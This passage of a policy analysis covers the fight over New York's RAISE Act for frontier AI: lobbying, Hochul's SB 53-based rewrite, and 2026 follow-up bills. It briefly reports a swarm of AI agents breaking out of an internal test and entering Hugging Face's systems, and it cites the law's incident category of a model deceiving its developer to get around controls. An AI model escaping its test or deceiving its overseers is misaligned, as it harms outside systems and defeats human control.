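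The AI Alliance worried that the reporting would distract from existing safety work. Some of the reporting would, since an engineer writing for the attorney general isn't testing models. But if the reporting takes roughly one employee, the company could hire someone else to do it.

Supporters also cited social media as a reason not to rely on voluntary practice. Adam Billen, vice president of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Andrews that the act would prevent a repeat of what happened with social media, which policymakers had left without significant legislation. Bores likewise complained to Tech Brew that legislators were trying to "graft on" policies for social media as much as 20 years late. The American Innovators Network replied that "AI is not social media", because AI is still developing and has more varied uses. It added that existing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal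 laws apply to AI.

The network's reply partly misses the point about timing. Existing laws mostly punish or compensate after the harm is done, which is little help if 100 people have already died. But while the comparison with social media supports acting early, it doesn't show what to enact. Legislators who act early have to guess which harms will matter, and the RAISE Act covers few of the harms that people usually blame on social media.

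### Responsibility for other people's misuse

CCIA objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what third parties do with their tools, "even when developers have no control over those uses". In the letter that the R Street Institute published, the trade groups compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road.

The bill that passed fines developers only for breaking its own duties, so a developer that had met them all would owe no fine under the act merely because a criminal later misused its model. The New York State Senate text also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. But the bill leaves other laws in place, so victims could still sue for ordinary negligence, and their lawyers might use the developer's published safety plan as evidence.

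Gounardes made his own car comparison, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car "with no seatbelt or airbags". His version is closer to the bill, because seatbelts protect people in crashes the manufacturer didn't cause, and a manufacturer can foresee that crashes will happen without predicting any particular one. The duty to consider misuse wasn't new either, because the companies at Seoul had promised to assess risks from the "foreseeable use and misuse" of their models, as AGORA records. CCIA's objection, like the AI Alliance's, is strongest for openly released models.

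### Would companies keep their models out of New York?

Bores also rejected the prediction that developers would withhold their best models from New York. He saw no economic reason for them to do so, and he pointed out in his op-ed that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware" after the cybersecurity rules.

Moving to Delaware would not have helped an AI company much anyway. The bill applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a developer could avoid the bill only by giving up its New York customers as well as its offices there. That would make little sense for a company that sells access to its models. The previous section's highest estimate for first-year compliance work was $562,000, which about 2,350 of the state's nearly 20 million residents would cover by paying $20 a month for a year. Legal risk would add to the cost, but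 even a $30 million fine for a repeat violation would equal a year's revenue from only 125,000 such subscriptions.

A company that gives its model away earns nothing directly from New Yorkers who download the weights, so it would lose no sales by shutting them out. It could do so by adding a line to the licence. Bores's answer works for developers with paying customers in the state, but the AI Alliance was speaking mainly for developers without them.

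## The fight over money, California's law and the governor's rewrite

On September 29, 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer that did business in California would now face state rules even if it left New York. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), welcomed the law in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* and said it proved that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible". But their opponents could now ask Hochul to replace the RAISE Act with California's weaker text instead of asking her to veto it.

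### A national standard or a minimum

Samuels made this argument in December, in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. She said New York could align its framework with the one California was already implementing, and "then we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs".

This argument is better than the ones she made in June because it doesn't depend on startups being large developers. The few companies that train frontier models have customers in both states and are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state. Two matching laws would in practice govern most leading American models without any action by Congress.

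But a stricter New York law could have done the same. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it could cover both states' requirements in one plan. Differing rules burden companies most when they conflict or duplicate work. The June bill barely conflicted with SB 53, though its separate definitions would have made companies check each event against two tests. Samuels' argument is a good reason for the states to share definitions and forms, but a weaker one for New York to drop its ban on releasing unsafe models.

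The sponsors wanted to treat California's law as a minimum. An anonymous source told Issie Lapowsky, who covered the governor's plans in Transformer, that copying a law meant as a floor would make it "suddenly become the ceiling". Lapowsky adds that a copy would be largely redundant, since the same companies already had to comply in California. It would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

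Bores partly agreed with the complaint about differing state rules. He told Tech Brew that a patchwork was a real problem and that "if 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good". He thought a federal law would be best for many of these issues, but he told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". Until Congress passed a law, he wanted states to try out rules, drop the bad ones and give Congress something to copy. He said it would be a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

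To show that states can correct their mistakes, Bores noted that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. That supports his claim that New York can revise a law quickly, and the state did revise the RAISE Act before it took effect. But the same figures might alarm a company that has to follow frequent changes in many states.

He preferred a federal law, but he did not support a federal ban on state laws. When President Trump announced an executive order against state AI regulation, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, said it showed that "Big Tech billionaires are the ones who are really in charge". These positions are consistent because a ban would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) concluded that the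 administration could probably do little to block the RAISE Act unless Congress acted.

### The campaign against the bill

The American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to state records that Transformer examined. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing petitions and social media posts. The group also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times, and its Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 and appeared about 2 million times. Some of the Facebook ads offered a form letter to send to the governor. Most of the advertising ran after the legislature had voted, when only Hochul could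 still stop or change the bill.

Leading the Future had far more money, with a budget of $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. David Dayen reported in The American Prospect that one of its affiliates released an ad in December claiming that Bores's bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe".

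The ad came out the same week Hochul sent legislators her rewrite, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky suggests that the group may also have wanted to influence her, and one source who had seen the rewrite said their gut reaction was that "the super PAC scared her". An ad released that week can hardly explain a complete redraft, though the November announcement might have had some influence.

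The sponsors had already raised the issue of money. Bores told Transformer that groups that had lost the substantive debate wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money", and he compared their tactics to those of tobacco and oil companies. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill. He said the consequences were the same whether the cause was "willful ignorance" or something "more nefarious".

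These charges are partly fair. The American Innovators Network paid to spread a misleading claim about startups, but its known spending was about $350,000, well short of the "millions" in the sponsors' statement on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). The larger figure may be right if it includes every company and trade group. The spending is also irrelevant to whether "unreasonable risk" was too vague, an objection that Anthropic and the AI Alliance had made in detail.

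### The campaign for it

Supporters also campaigned. On December 12 the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) published a letter to Hochul from more than 100 New York parents, some of whom had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media. The parents asked her to sign the bill as passed and argued that companies confident in their products would welcome testing to prove them safe.

The parents' letter overstated what the bill would do for children. They wrote that it would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until the company fixed the problem. But the release ban covered only critical harm, and a chatbot that endangered individual children would almost never meet that test. The parents also praised the bill for not creating a new bureaucracy, but the final law created one.

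Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act. The pollster Matthew Shelter presented the results in *NEW POLL*, an article that also urged politicians to support the bill. He reported that 60% of voters thought the act would make families safer and 9% thought it would not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% backed the act without saying it would make families safer.

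Sources also describe the 84% figure differently. In Shelter's headline, 84% support the act itself, while in The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, 84% support "the bill's goals". Many people who want to prevent AI disasters may have no opinion on compute thresholds or 72-hour deadlines. The poll is good evidence that regulating AI was popular, but it doesn't show whether voters preferred the June text to California's.

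Both camps also raised money for the governor. Dayen reports fundraisers by Tech:NYC and by Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". Nobody has shown otherwise, and since both sides raised money, donations alone can't explain the outcome. Still, it is awkward that Bores, who complained about money in politics, was raising it for the official who would decide on his bill.

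### Three versions of the law

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Sources told Lapowsky and Route Fifty that she was presenting it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Route Fifty's sources thought a veto likely if she would not compromise. She signed the bill on December 19 after agreeing to changes. The agreed text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

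| | Bill as passed | Hochul's proposal | Agreed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
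| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million and $3 million |
| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | No | No |

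The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' clearest gain in the negotiations, but it applies to a much shorter list of events. Under the agreed law, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only event that counts without causing harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Bores had once given China stealing a model's code as an obvious example of a reportable incident, but a company would have to report that theft only if it killed or injured someone.

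The loss of the release ban matters most. A company must still follow its own safety plan, so the state can fine it for skipping a test that the plan requires. But the law has no general rule against releasing a dangerous model if the company follows a weak plan. The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. The agreed text provides only for fines, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place. For the smallest company with the full duties, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

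One of Lapowsky's sources said dropping the distillation rule "let China off the hook". That exaggerates the loss, because the June rule would rarely have covered a company that only distilled models. The switch from spending to revenue matters more, since it removes the full duties from any lab, foreign or American, that spends heavily before it earns much.

Such a lab still has some duties under the agreed law. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's main fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. But these lesser duties apply regardless of training cost, so a startup that passed 10^26 operations for $60 million would have them, whereas the June bill would not have covered it. The version Samuels welcomed can therefore, in theory,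 cover smaller companies than the one she criticized, though it requires very little of them.

The agreed law is also stronger than the June bill in a few places. With each new model, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Bores had complained that companies were releasing models without safety cards. This requirement, which came from California, addresses that more directly than his own bill did. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, about half the June figure.

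Hochul explained her changes in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her criticism resembles the objection about "unreasonable risk", and it is a legitimate reason to change the text. She could have asked for a definition of the term, but her rewrite instead removed the ban that used it.

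Hochul's first offer may have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and the article does not specify which language. The claim is consistent with Samuels' call for a similar framework, since she never asked for an identical one. But the sources disliked the rewrite and had a reason to make Hochul look more extreme than the industry.

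### Both sides claim victory

On the day of signing, Samuels thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). The framework was now mostly the one she had asked for, and she did not repeat the June warning that the state would squander its lead in AI.

The sponsors celebrated too. Gounardes called the signing "an enormous win", and said in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". The only comparable law at the time was California's SB 53, and his claim is mostly right. Besides the deadline, the sponsors had won higher fines for repeat violations, a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can charge developers for its costs and add reporting requirements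 by regulation. However, SB 53 has new protections for whistleblowers that New York's law lacks.

Bores said the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". It did go further than California's law, but only slightly. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York had copied much of California's text, and that many people saw the change as a concession to the technology industry. Samuels got the common framework, and the industry no longer faced the release ban or the largest fines. The sponsors kept a faster warning system and gained an office that could tighten the rules later without a new law.

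### The law and its authors in 2026

Hochul signed the chapter amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The June text would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after signing, so developers also gained more than nine months. The new office got its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

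Bores lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). In an article listed on his author page at The Nation (*Alex Bores*, 2026), Bores had put Silicon Valley's spending against him at $10 million. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, puts Leading the Future's spending at more than $7.6 million.

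He also had wealthy allies. Public First Action, which had received $20 million from Anthropic, spent money on his side. So did Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that had raised $5 million by mid-June, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026). Outside spending on the race passed $40 million, and if the total was close to that figure, Leading the Future accounted for less than a fifth of it. With so much money on several sides and a crowded field, the result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

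In September Bores started a nonprofit, Who Decides, to help advocacy groups develop AI policies. He told Gioino that a coalition of 55 organizations had backed the act, and that the opposition was always "a small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no AI regulation at all. That may describe some of the venture capitalists, but it is unfair to Tech:NYC, which had asked for California's rules and welcomed the law built on them.

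Gounardes returned to the parts that the negotiations had removed. In May 2026 he introduced a bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on outside verification of developers' compliance. Another of his bills, S10456, would have the new office set minimum standards for safety plans to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the New York State Senate. Hochul was also moving in this direction. In September she again followed California's lead, suggesting that the state might need an AI "kill switch" (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). Bores had left a shutdown requirement out of his first draft two years earlier.

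At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much more ambitious bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whether or not they had revenue. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices, and the attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities. The state could also limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research, which the 2025 bill did not allow.

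The sponsors of the new bill cited recent incidents, including one in July in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The June 2025 bill would probably have required the developer to report such an event as autonomous behaviour that showed an increased risk. Under the law that takes effect in January, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt, the damage reached $1 billion, or the agents deceived their developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

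"It's time to rein in the AI arms race," Gounardes said of the new bill. Opponents who had expected the first law to lead to stricter ones could now cite this bill as an example, though Gounardes had openly called the original a "first step" when the Senate passed it. Bores had defended the original as "light-touch", but that description would not fit the new bill, which would let the state limit a company's computing power.
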